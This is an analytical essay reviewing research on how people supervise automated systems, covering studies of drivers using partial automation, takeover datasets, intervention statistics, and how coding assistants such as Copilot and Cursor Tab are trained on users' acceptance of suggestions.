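McWilliams and Ward reviewed 20 papers on partly automated driving, nearly all of which used simulators. Each experiment had between 10 and 184 participants. They left out studies in which drivers had a second task, such as using a phone, so the drivers were supposed only to supervise. The usual sign of a vigilance decrement in these studies is that drivers react more slowly to a dangerous event the longer they have been driving, and more slowly than drivers who steer the car themselves.

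In the largest experiment, 184 people drove for 35 minutes, some entirely by hand and others with the option of partial automation. Both groups reported feeling less engaged afterward than before, and the drop was greater among those who used automation. In another experiment, with 168 people, drivers rated partial automation as less work than manual driving. These are drivers' own reports, collected afterward. The reaction-time data are also limited, because both experiments staged only one critical event per driver. This design makes sense because a driver who has just watched the automation fail will be on guard for the next failure.

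Two of the 20 papers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. One recorded 25 people on 10-minute drives and the other 20 people on 5-minute drives. Most of the vigilance decrement develops over the first 15 minutes, so these drives ended too soon to capture all of it. They may help researchers find a brain signal of inattention, but they can't show how attention changes over an hour-long commute.

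Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, tracked the eyes of 34 people in a converted Peugeot facing a panoramic screen. The study simulated Level 3 automation, which watches the road itself and asks the driver to take over when necessary, so the drivers had less reason to supervise than Level 2 drivers do. A tablet beside them showed the speed limit, the type of road and upcoming hazards.

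People spent about 60% more of their time looking at the tablet under automation than when driving by hand, and only a third as much looking at the speedometer. Time spent looking at the road and its surroundings did not differ significantly between the two modes, so Cai and colleagues' direct comparison doesn't support their conclusion that manual driving drew more attention to the road.

Cai and colleagues cite a contrasting result from Pipkorn and colleagues (2024), whose drivers directed 75.4% of their gaze at the road when driving manually and 41.2% under automation. Cai and colleagues list that study among those that gave drivers other things to do, whereas their own drivers had nothing else to do. This matches the 1993 experiments, in which people missed failures when other tasks competed for their attention. The two driving studies may have differed in other ways too, so the comparison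 is suggestive at best.

Looking at the road is also an imperfect sign of attention. Merritt and colleagues describe two failed attempts to prevent complacency by moving the automated task to the center of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing it.

### Planted errors in a code editor

Planting failures is easier in software than in a car. For *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built Clover, an extension for a common code editor that suggests one line at a time, and tested it on 55 students in a first-year Java course at Temple University. The students had an hour to solve a standard exercise. Occasionally Clover suggested a line that was deliberately wrong for what the student was doing, such as one that counted down where the program needed to count up. Students who accepted such a line failed that attention check. The students didn't know about the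 checks in advance, and their course credit didn't depend on how well they did.

| What happened to a suggestion | Average per student |
|---|---|
| Accepted as it was | 18.4 |
| Accepted, then edited | 17.7 |
| Accepted, then deleted | 0.6 |
| Ignored | 36.3 |

These averages add up to 73 suggestions per student, so students kept about a quarter of them unchanged. A log of Tab presses would also include the lines that students accepted and then edited or deleted, which doubles the acceptance rate to about half. Students also varied widely. Ten of the 55 never kept a line unchanged after accepting it with Tab, while a few accepted so many that the standard deviation is larger than the mean.

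Students took 12.2 seconds on average to respond to a suggestion in any way, and individual averages ranged from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds. An editor using the 10-second rule that RLinf describes would often have reported a rejection while these students were still deciding. However, the response times include everything before the student's next action, even time spent looking at another part of the screen.

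Hutchison and colleagues analyze the checks mainly through correlations. Students who accepted suggestions with Tab more often also failed more checks, with a correlation of 0.73 on a scale from −1 to 1. Much of this correlation follows from the definitions, because students can fail a check only by accepting a suggestion, so it is weaker evidence of carelessness than it appears. If students accepted lines at random, those who accepted more would still fail more checks. A student who ignored everything Clover offered would pass every check without reading a word.

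Measuring attention requires comparing how the same student treats good and bad suggestions. Suppose one student accepts 80% of the ordinary suggestions and 20% of the planted bad ones, while another accepts 50% of each. The first student accepts more in total and is clearly paying more attention. The correlation can't distinguish a class of students like the first from a class of students like the second.

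The evidence on looking time avoids this problem but is weak. Students who took longer to respond failed somewhat fewer checks (a correlation of −0.26), but with 55 people, that is about as large a correlation as chance could plausibly produce. They also did slightly worse on the exercise (−0.17), although the paper's discussion describes this relationship as slightly positive. A long pause might mean careful reading, confusion or a distraction. *An Eye for AI* (2026) recorded the gaze of 35 professional and student developers alongside their responses to suggestions, and this kind of data could distinguish between these explanations.

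Clover shows that a developer can plant known errors in an ordinary-looking product and record who accepts them. The developer could then estimate the share of errors that users catch, which is the missing input to the statistical corrections. The estimate would apply only to errors that resemble the planted ones, and a reversed counter is easier to spot than a subtle security flaw. Bainbridge's warning also applies, because programmers who learned that their editor was inserting errors on purpose might reasonably switch it off.

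### Is it wrong to look away?

The word "complacency" implies blame. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, defines it as self-satisfaction based on an "unjustified assumption" that all is well. But someone with three jobs and a machine that does one of them fairly reliably ought to spend most of their time on the other two. In the 1992 report, the experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the meters were automated, but also to supervise the automation. A participant who followed the first instruction too closely would have looked complacent.

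A small calculation shows when it is sensible to look away. Let *p* be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, *L* the cost of missing the error and *c* the cost of checking. Assuming that a check always finds the error, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a programmer needs 10 seconds to check a line and would lose 10 minutes to debugging if a bad one got through. Checking saves time on average if more than one line in 60 is bad. If one line in 20 is bad, it is faster to check them all. If one in 200 is bad, it is faster to accept them all and debug later. A programmer who stops checking as the assistant improves may therefore be choosing the faster option.

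Merritt and colleagues also point out that it is circular to infer complacency from a missed error and then use complacency to explain why the person missed it.

Defenders of the concept can answer by measuring complacency against the best rate of checking instead of the outcome. If the best plan is to glance at the meters every five seconds, a person who glances every 20 seconds is monitoring too little even if nothing goes wrong. Someone who glances every five seconds but misses a fault has had bad luck. Merritt and colleagues accept that shifting attention toward manual tasks may be rational when the automation is reliable, but note that it can still lead people to discover errors late or miss them.

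The 1992 results suggest that efficient use of attention does not fully explain how participants monitored the automation. Participants whose routine missed seven malfunctions in every block did not catch a larger share than those whose routine missed two, though they had more reason to watch the meters closely. Participants with the unchanging routine also did not steer the target significantly better, although one would expect them to if they had been saving their attention for it. With 24 participants, a real difference could have gone undetected, but the pattern looks more like habit than a deliberate division of attention.

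The formula also does not specify whose losses count toward *L*. The programmer counts the debugging time, but a security flaw may do far more harm to other people, and a missed error can be recorded as approval in the training data for the next version. Checking less can therefore be the best choice for a user even when it is worse overall for the people affected.

Some psychologists instead study complacency as a personality trait. Merritt and colleagues surveyed 475 people online and found that those with more favorable attitudes toward monitoring said they would check automation more often in a set of imagined situations. The correlation between these attitudes and complacency in the imagined situations was −0.42. But both measures came from the same questionnaire, and how carefully people say they would monitor a machine is poor evidence of how carefully they do.

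### An hour in the laboratory and a year on the road

None of the drives that McWilliams and Ward list lasted more than an hour, and Clover's students also worked for an hour. Customers use these products for months, and the failures they are watching for are much rarer. McWilliams and Ward cite an analysis of one partly automated vehicle on real roads, whose driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles. At one action every 200 miles, about four in five 40-minute drives at 60 miles an hour would include nothing to react to. Experimenters can't pay people for that many uneventful hours, so they make failures more common. The better routine in the cockpit experiment failed every five minutes, which at 60 miles an hour would be every five miles.

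Laboratory figures could be too optimistic, because participants see many failures in a short time, know they are being watched and have had no time to get bored or lose their manual skills. The figures could also be too pessimistic, because nobody in a simulator can get hurt and newcomers don't yet know the system's weaknesses. After six months, a driver may have learned that the car handles the highway well but misjudges one junction, and may relax on the highway and watch closely at the junction. An hour-long experiment can't detect that kind of learning. Only studies that follow drivers on real roads, such as those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), can show whether it outweighs the effect of boredom.

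## Observations of drivers who supervise driver assistance

Researchers who follow drivers on real roads film them and record where their hands and eyes are, because they can't plant failures and count how many the drivers catch. IIHS, a nonprofit funded by US auto insurers, ran two such studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Each participant had a car for a month.

### A month with a Volvo

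For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent two 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. After about 90 minutes of training, participants used the car as they would their own. Analysts coded video of the drivers for activities that occupy the eyes and hands, such as holding a phone, eating or grooming. They included only highway driving above 25 miles an hour.

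The trial ran from 2016 to 2019. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during routine service, though the researchers had not asked them to. Reagan and colleagues therefore split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B between the two, and group C after both. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on distracting activities.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
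|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at the start of the month, but more distracted with it by the end. Group C drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start. IIHS's public summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), states that all three groups were more distracted when using the system. That is true of the last two weeks, but not of the first two for groups A and B.

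The last column calls for caution because Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of only 36 minutes in the second half of the trial. The 24.7% therefore amounts to about nine minutes, and a single driver could change it noticeably. In groups A and C, the difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in the last two weeks was not statistically significant.

Group C differed from the others in more than its software. The researchers had begun recruiting by weekly highway mileage, and this group's training emphasized the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. It is unclear which of these changes mattered. Drivers who already want to do something else, such as eat, may also switch on Pilot Assist first. They would then be distracted more often with the system on even if it hadn't caused the wish to eat, though it may still have made eating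 at 60 miles an hour seem reasonable.

IIHS first reported in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) that ten Volvo drivers, whose data became group A, were more than twice as likely to show inattention after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. It later found mistakes in how analysts had coded the video, had all the Volvo footage recoded, and raised the figure to more than three times. The analysts made these mistakes even though, unlike drivers, they could pause and replay what they were judging.

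### Learning what stops the warning

The other study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), concerned Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. It followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove 2020 Tesla Model 3s. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles.

Autopilot in these cars monitored attention only through a sensor that detected whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. A warning began silently, with a small icon, a flashing blue light and a message to apply slight force to the wheel. If the driver didn't respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car added tones. At the last stage it sounded a continuous alarm, slowed down, and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

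Between the first and the fourth week, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 Autopilot miles, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. The second estimate is rough because there were only 72 escalations in all, and the data are compatible with a fall of between 23% and 83%.

In video of the seconds around a first-stage reminder, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points. Drivers also became quicker to let go of the wheel again after a reminder stopped. Yet judging by escalations alone, they had become more attentive. The evidence on where they looked is less clear. The share of time spent glancing down or over the shoulder rose by 9 points, but the share spent glancing at the car's central display fell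 by 8 points, so time spent looking at the road can hardly have changed.

A 26% rise in reminders also understates how much the drivers changed, because many of the early reminders were false alarms. A hand resting on the wheel often didn't turn it enough for the sensor to register. In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of warnings, but by the fourth week this fell to 43%. Combining these shares with the reminder rates gives only a rough breakdown, because the analysts couldn't see the driver's hands in nearly a fifth of the clips.

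| Per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Week 1 | Week 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders | 262 | 331 | +26% |
| With a hand already on the wheel | 210 | 142 | −32% |
| With both hands off the wheel | 52 | 189 | +260% |

Reminders to drivers who had let go of the wheel more than tripled, while false alarms fell by about a third. The car's count of reminders alone would have shown a modest increase.

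Sixteen warnings escalated to a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver. Lockouts were also an unreliable sign of hands-off driving. In eight of the nine where analysts could see the driver's hands, a hand was on the wheel when the warning began. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them two seconds after the lockout.

Drivers stopped two-thirds of all warnings by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee. Mueller and colleagues conclude that warnings shape behavior, and the data support this, since drivers learned within weeks to do what the sensor required. But the sensor required only a nudge, which people can give while reading a text message.

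The study covers only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one. A driver who looked at a phone for a minute but nudged the wheel in time would have set off no warning, and so would not appear in the analysis. Mueller and colleagues also can't say whether four weeks was long enough for habits to settle.

Neither study shows whether experienced drivers relax mainly where the system is reliable. That would require a record of where the car made mistakes as well as where the driver looked away.

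### Cars that watch the driver's eyes

A camera facing the driver can check for more than a nudge of the steering wheel. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that Cadillac's Super Cruise uses one to monitor whether the driver is looking at the road, and that Autopilot has done so since 2021. Mueller and colleagues report that the Autopilot cars in their study did not yet rely on the camera.

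Cameras differ in how easily drivers can defeat them. For IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, engineers blocked the lens, hid the driver's face, and had the driver look down or, in hands-free systems, hold a phone-sized foam block. A system should not start under those conditions, or should issue an alert if it is already on. None of the 14 systems met every requirement, though Ford's came very close.

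Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, was on in both crashes that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles*. According to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, one driver was looking for navigation information on the car's screen, and the other was impaired and using a phone. The crashes show that good results in a test with a blocked lens and a foam block don't guarantee an attentive driver. Two crashes can't show how often drivers monitored by a camera look away, because federal investigators don't examine uneventful drives.

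More cars will soon be able to record where their drivers are looking. A European Union rule that took effect in July 2026 requires distraction warnings in all new cars, which makes cabin cameras standard equipment, according to *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026). If manufacturers recorded the driver's gaze with each takeover, they could at least distinguish drivers who had been watching the road from those who had just looked up.

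### Why drivers take over

An attentive driver may take over for reasons largely unrelated to a mistake by the car. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and of FSD Beta, the earlier name of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. She asked when they switched the systems off and when the systems switched themselves off, and sorted the answers into 35 reasons. The table lists some of them.

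| Reason | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Turns other than unprotected left turns | 186 |
| Obstacles and other road users | 149 |
| Driver expects the system to fail | 138 |
| Bad weather | 75 |
| New software release | 35 |
| Passenger's discomfort | 28 |
| Enjoyment of driving | 17 |
| Length or purpose of the trip | 14 |
| Fear of angering other drivers | 12 |
| System switches itself off for no apparent reason | 8 |
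| Embarrassment | 2 |

The table counts how often drivers mentioned each reason for taking over, not how often they took over. Nordhoff counted mentions with a program that looked for pairs of key terms close together in the transcripts, so one talkative driver could add several. The program also missed many mentions. For example, embarrassment has a count of two, even though Nordhoff kept only reasons that at least five people had given. The table is therefore a useful list of reasons, but its counts are nearly useless for ranking them.

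Some of these takeovers give a developer no information about errors. One driver switched the system off at traffic lights to enjoy full acceleration. Another drove by hand on a trip around the corner for a sandwich. In the formula for logged takeovers, these count as needless, even though the drivers had their own reasons for them.

Takeovers made for social reasons are harder to classify. One driver saw a woman standing on a corner with her dog and switched FSD off before the turn, expecting that the car would turn badly and the woman would think the driver incompetent. Another said his wife had mentioned divorce papers if he used FSD with her in the car again. If the car does turn awkwardly, the first driver has found a real defect, but probably not a dangerous one. That takeover should be kept in the data but not counted as a prevented crash.

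Many drivers took over because they expected a failure. It's often impossible to tell afterward whether they were right, because the log has no record of what the car would have done without the intervention. One man took over during a turn while a colleague was riding with him. The colleague thought the car would have made the turn but agreed that it had looked scary.

New software releases affect both how many takeovers drivers make and how many miles they drive with the system on. One driver tried each release on the same stretches of road and, if it did something really bad a few times, stopped using it until the next one. Another gave up the system for about a month after it braked from 80 miles an hour to 40 on a clear highway. So a bad release may produce a burst of takeovers from people testing it. Takeovers may then fall because the people it alarmed have gone back to driving by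 hand, and a developer could mistake that fall for an improvement.

The "random" disengagements in Nordhoff's study were cases where the car prompted the driver to take over and the driver couldn't see why. A log that doesn't record whether the car or the driver ended the session would mix these cases with drivers' own decisions.

Nordhoff found her interviewees through Tesla forums, Reddit, Discord and other social media; 91% were men and 30% were engineers. People who join an online forum about their car are probably more interested than most owners in testing new releases, and perhaps more willing to put up with a car that swerves. The interviews can show that a reason exists, but not how common it is among ordinary owners.

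### Inside 16,446 takeovers

Video and sensor data can show what happened around a takeover without relying on the driver's memory. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings come from openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to many cars. Openpilot was controlling the car in about a third of the clips, and in the rest it was only recording while the manufacturer's system controlled the car. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the system switched off to ten seconds after.

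Sixty percent of these takeovers were routine. The driver was about to turn in 4,192 clips, change lanes in 2,581, and stop at a red light, stop sign or similar control in 3,090. After reviewing the video and discarding unclear cases, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued along its lane or behind another vehicle. Treating every takeover as a possible error would have given them more than two and a half times as many to start with.

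The remaining 6,206 takeovers aren't confirmed system errors either, because the review only removed those with an obvious other purpose. Reviewers also disagreed about the purpose of some takeovers. When team members relabeled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, they chose the same label 79% of the time. A developer who sorts clips this way should expect similar disagreement, even with 20 seconds of video and a full set of sensor readings.

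The same filter would not work for FSD. If a system only follows its lane, a driver takes over before a left turn because the system can't make it. FSD is supposed to make the turn itself. Drivers in Nordhoff's interviews mentioned turns more often than any other reason for taking over, so discarding those takeovers would remove some of the most useful clips.

A single time in a log also makes the moment of takeover look more definite than it is. In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off. The median gap was 0.08 seconds, partly because pressing the brake is a common way to switch assistance off. An error that led to the takeover may have begun several seconds earlier.

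Danger often continued to grow after the driver took control. Wang and Zhou measure it by time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 meters behind another and closing at 10 meters per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

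This doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. They took over because the gap was closing, and brakes take time to work. Wang and Zhou show that time to collision starts to rise only when

braking relative to the vehicle ahead > (closing speed)² / gap

In the example, that is 100 / 30, or about 3.3 meters per second squared, which is fairly hard braking. Half as much, sustained, would be just enough to avoid a collision. A driver who braked steadily at 2.5 meters per second squared would stop closing the gap with 10 meters to spare, but the time to collision would keep falling for the first second or so. Wang and Zhou also caution that the recordings can't show what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

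A developer who saves only the car's state at the moment of takeover would underestimate how close many of these drivers came to a crash.

Some of these takeovers may happen because the driver would already have braked, even if the car was not about to crash. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then used it to simulate one second of human driving during the assisted approach. A takeover was more likely when the car was closing the gap faster, relative to the size of the gap, than the simulated driver. This measure improved predictions only slightly.

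Other clips contained better evidence of a fault. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as very hard braking or a small gap. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 97 of those, that vehicle was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared in it late or had data inconsistent with the video. An engineer would most want to see these clips, though the recordings don't show which component failed.

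Volunteers contributed many of the drives in ADAS-TO, so it also draws on enthusiasts. It has no clips of errors that drivers missed without harm, because it includes only clips of the system switching off. Wang and Zhou note that estimating how often takeovers occur would require recordings of continuous driving.

### Four buttons for a takeover

Tesla asks drivers why they took over. Drivers have been able to send a voice note after a takeover since 2023, and the on-screen question used to disappear after a few seconds if they ignored it. The question became compulsory with FSD version 14.3.2, in late April 2026. Electrek reports that Tesla then changed it twice in quick succession. The first version offered Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. Tesla replaced Other with Navigation after drivers complained that they couldn't report a bad route. The next revision labeled the buttons Preference,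 Discomfort, Navigation and Critical, and shrank the box, which had been covering the controls for navigation, climate and drive selection.

Electrek interprets the purpose as getting cleaner training data by having drivers classify every takeover. The four buttons could separate a wrong exit from a near miss, which would be valuable, but they fit Nordhoff's reasons for takeovers less well. A driver who wanted to accelerate away from a light can press Preference, but so can one who was embarrassed by a clumsy turn, and the developer would want to treat those cases differently. If the car brakes for a shadow while a truck is close behind, both Discomfort and Critical are accurate.

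Random taps do more damage than the blanks they replaced, because a blank shows that the reason is missing, while a random tap looks like a considered answer. Suppose that 10% of takeovers are critical, and that drivers tap one of the four buttons at random after 30% of all takeovers. Drivers then label 7% of takeovers critical through considered answers and another 7.5% through random taps, for a total of 14.5%. The reported rate is 45% higher than the true rate, and about half of the clips labeled critical got that label from a random tap.

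If Tesla knew how often drivers tapped at random, and that those taps were spread equally across the four buttons, it could correct the total. The taps probably aren't spread equally, since drivers in a hurry may hit whichever button is nearest. Even with a correct total, Tesla would have to review the clips to tell which labels were wrong.

Electrek found that drivers can clear the question faster by pressing the microphone button on the steering wheel twice, which sends an empty voice note. Tesla presumably didn't intend this, but an empty recording is better data than a random tap because software can recognize it as empty. A "Skip" button would serve the same purpose without requiring drivers to know a trick. Electrek proposes a dismiss button with a time limit.

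### Miles between interventions

Outsiders can't see Tesla's labels, but they can see figures for miles between interventions, and they often compare these figures as if they measured the same thing. *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025) gives a figure of 17,311 miles per intervention for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, based on 2023 data. For FSD version 13.2, it gives 724 highway miles per critical intervention, from a website where Tesla drivers submit their own records.

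The Waymo figure comes from the annual reports that California required from companies testing self-driving cars. Trained test drivers supervised those cars. Under the state's rules, a disengagement counted only when the technology failed or when safety required the driver to take over, and each company judged which takeovers qualified. A company could therefore report fewer disengagements by improving its cars, testing on easier streets or judging takeovers more leniently. Tesla customers using FSD fell outside these rules because FSD is a Level 2 system.

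In January 2025, Musk praised the rise in the crowdsourced figure for miles per critical intervention, which had been 85 with version 12.5, as exponential improvement. Tesla had not released its own intervention data at that point. Hetzner points out that part of the gain came from a single change, when Tesla started using on highways a type of software it already used in cities. In city driving, the same website showed a rise from 21 to 40 miles.

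Because these rates differ so much, the mix of roads can affect the average more than the software does. At 724 miles per critical intervention on highways and 40 in cities, drivers who split their miles equally would average 76. If they drove 80% of their miles on highways, they would average 164 with no change to the car.

The sample was also very small. According to Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled*, drivers had logged only about 8,000 miles on version 13 when Musk shared the figure. Even if all of those were highway miles, 724 miles per intervention would mean only about 11 interventions, so few that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 400 to 1,450 miles. A month later, the number of miles had almost doubled and the highway figure had dropped to 624. Chance could easily explain that drop, so neither the good first month nor the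 drop was good evidence of a trend, let alone of exponential improvement.

Electrek compared the crowdsourced figures with a target attributed to Tesla's head of FSD, who wanted FSD to go as far between critical interventions as human drivers go between collisions, roughly 700,000 miles. It concluded that FSD needed to improve about 1,400-fold. This treats every critical intervention as a crash that the driver prevented. Some would have been crashes, but in others the car or another driver would have reacted in time, so the true gap could be much smaller. It could also be larger, because errors that drivers miss aren't counted.

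Car design also affects disengagement counts. When a driver steers slightly within the lane, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stay on, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stop centering the car, as IIHS explains in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. The same small movement around a pothole could therefore count as a disengagement in a Tesla but not in a Ford.

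Tesla now reports the safety of FSD by comparing the collision rate of cars using it with that of manually driven Teslas and with an estimate for all US vehicles based on government data. The published method does not include a takeover rate. Tesla considers the comparison within its own fleet the most direct because all those cars record collisions in the same way. This is an advantage over the national estimate, which relies on the Tesla fleet's ratio of highway to other collisions because the government data have no comparable breakdown.

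A collision rate comes closer to what passengers and pedestrians care about, and it doesn't depend on drivers pressing the right button. But it measures the car and its supervisor together. If FSD made ten dangerous errors and drivers caught all ten, the collision rate would be the same as if FSD had made none.

Comparing FSD with manual driving also raises a selection problem, even if both are recorded identically. Drivers told Nordhoff that they switch the system off in bad weather, heavy traffic and other situations that they don't trust it to handle. Those miles count as manual driving, which makes manual driving look more dangerous and FSD safer than they would on the same roads in the same conditions. Tesla would also need to decide how to count a crash that happens two seconds after a takeover. Danger often keeps growing after the driver takes control, so counting such a crash as manual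 driving would keep it off FSD's record even though FSD may have created the danger.

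## Records from coding assistants

Coding assistants leave a fuller record of each correction than cars do. The record includes the suggestion, the surrounding code and often what had happened to the suggestion an hour or a month later. An engineer can also run a rejected suggestion afterward to see whether it worked. Companies have published more about how they train on these records, so outsiders can check whether users' reactions are a good measure of the code's quality.

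### What the tools log

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied the version of GitHub Copilot from August 2022. Each entry in its log had four parts: the time, the event (a suggestion shown, accepted or rejected), the code sent to the model, and the suggestion. Two weeks of logs from 535 Microsoft programmers contained 168,807 displayed suggestions and 33,523 acceptances, which makes an acceptance rate of 19.9%. (The paper gives 21.4%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

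Newer tools track the code for longer. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, reports that Cursor measures the fraction of an agent's changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals, which it calls the Keep Rate. Cursor also has a language model read the user's replies to judge whether they were satisfied. Each of these records could have at least one cause other than the obvious one.

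| Record | Obvious meaning | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The programmer saw the suggestion | They were looking at something else |
| Acceptance | The suggestion was useful | They wanted to see it properly formatted before deciding |
| Rejection | The suggestion was bad | They were thinking and kept typing |
| Later edit | The suggestion was flawed | The requirements changed |
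| Survival | The code was good | Nobody reread it |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | The agent failed | The user changed their mind |

The log doesn't show what the programmer was doing. In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers go back over 1,096 suggestions and label what they had been doing each time, such as checking the suggestion or thinking about their code. A model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time using the log alone, and 84% of the time with the labels. Acceptance also depends on things that have little to do with the code. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that accepted suggestions were more likely to involve developers and projects with many past acceptances, and older versions of the editor.

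Even so, a tool needs some estimate of acceptance to decide when to interrupt. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues derive a rule from the programmer's time. Under simple assumptions, a suggestion saves time only if

chance of acceptance > (time to check it + delay) / (time to write the code by hand − time to edit the accepted suggestion)

The threshold is the time spent on checking and delay divided by the time saved by editing instead of writing. If checking takes 4 seconds, the delay is 1 second, writing takes 30 seconds and editing takes 10, the threshold is 5/20, or 25%. The rule omits harm to other people, which a programmer also leaves out when deciding whether to check a line.

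### Cursor Tab and the value of silence

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues explain its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

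0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when *p* is above 25%. A developer who wanted a 40% threshold could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on any further suggestions that might follow it elsewhere in the file.

Training on this reward teaches the model when not to make a suggestion, without a separate filter. In 2022, Copilot had such a filter, which used 11 features of the situation to score each suggestion and hid any that scored below 15%.

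The new Tab model, released in September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes on equal traffic, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. GitHub published similar figures for three 2025 releases of Copilot's next edit suggestions, and the same calculation applies to them.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total acceptances (calculated) |
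|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

Only the April release clearly gave programmers more suggestions that they wanted. The other three mostly removed unwanted suggestions, which is still worth doing. If the old Tab model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to 487, and the total reward under Cursor's simplified formula would more than double, from 50 to 106, even though users accepted only three more suggestions.

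Staying silent also means withholding some useful suggestions. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues calculated that a filter could hide 52.9% of Copilot's suggestions, of which programmers would have rejected 91.3%. That sounds like a very accurate filter, but the remaining 8.7% amount to a fifth of all the suggestions that programmers accepted. The acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to about 38%. (The paper says 45.6%, because its formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.)

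A developer can also raise the acceptance rate by making suggestions shorter, since the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution. To test this, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to choose how much of a known correct solution to display for 164 programming problems. When the prompt already included a line or more of the solution, the portion with the highest predicted acceptance was within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was a single word fragment. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model was trained on Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with. Still, it shows why Cursor might want its real reward to account for length.

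RLinf's reproduction of Cursor's method is weaker evidence than it looks, because it involved no real users and a language model scored the completions. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above that of a model about twenty times its size, but this mainly confirms that reinforcement learning can raise the score it trains on.

### Composer and its users

Composer is Cursor's agent model, which edits files and runs commands at the user's request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that computers are easy to simulate but the people using them are not, so a model trained only in simulation will have users who differ from the simulated ones. Training on real sessions removes that mismatch.

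In each cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version. Cursor reports three results from A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, for Composer 1.5:

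- Edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%.
- Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.
- Latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%.

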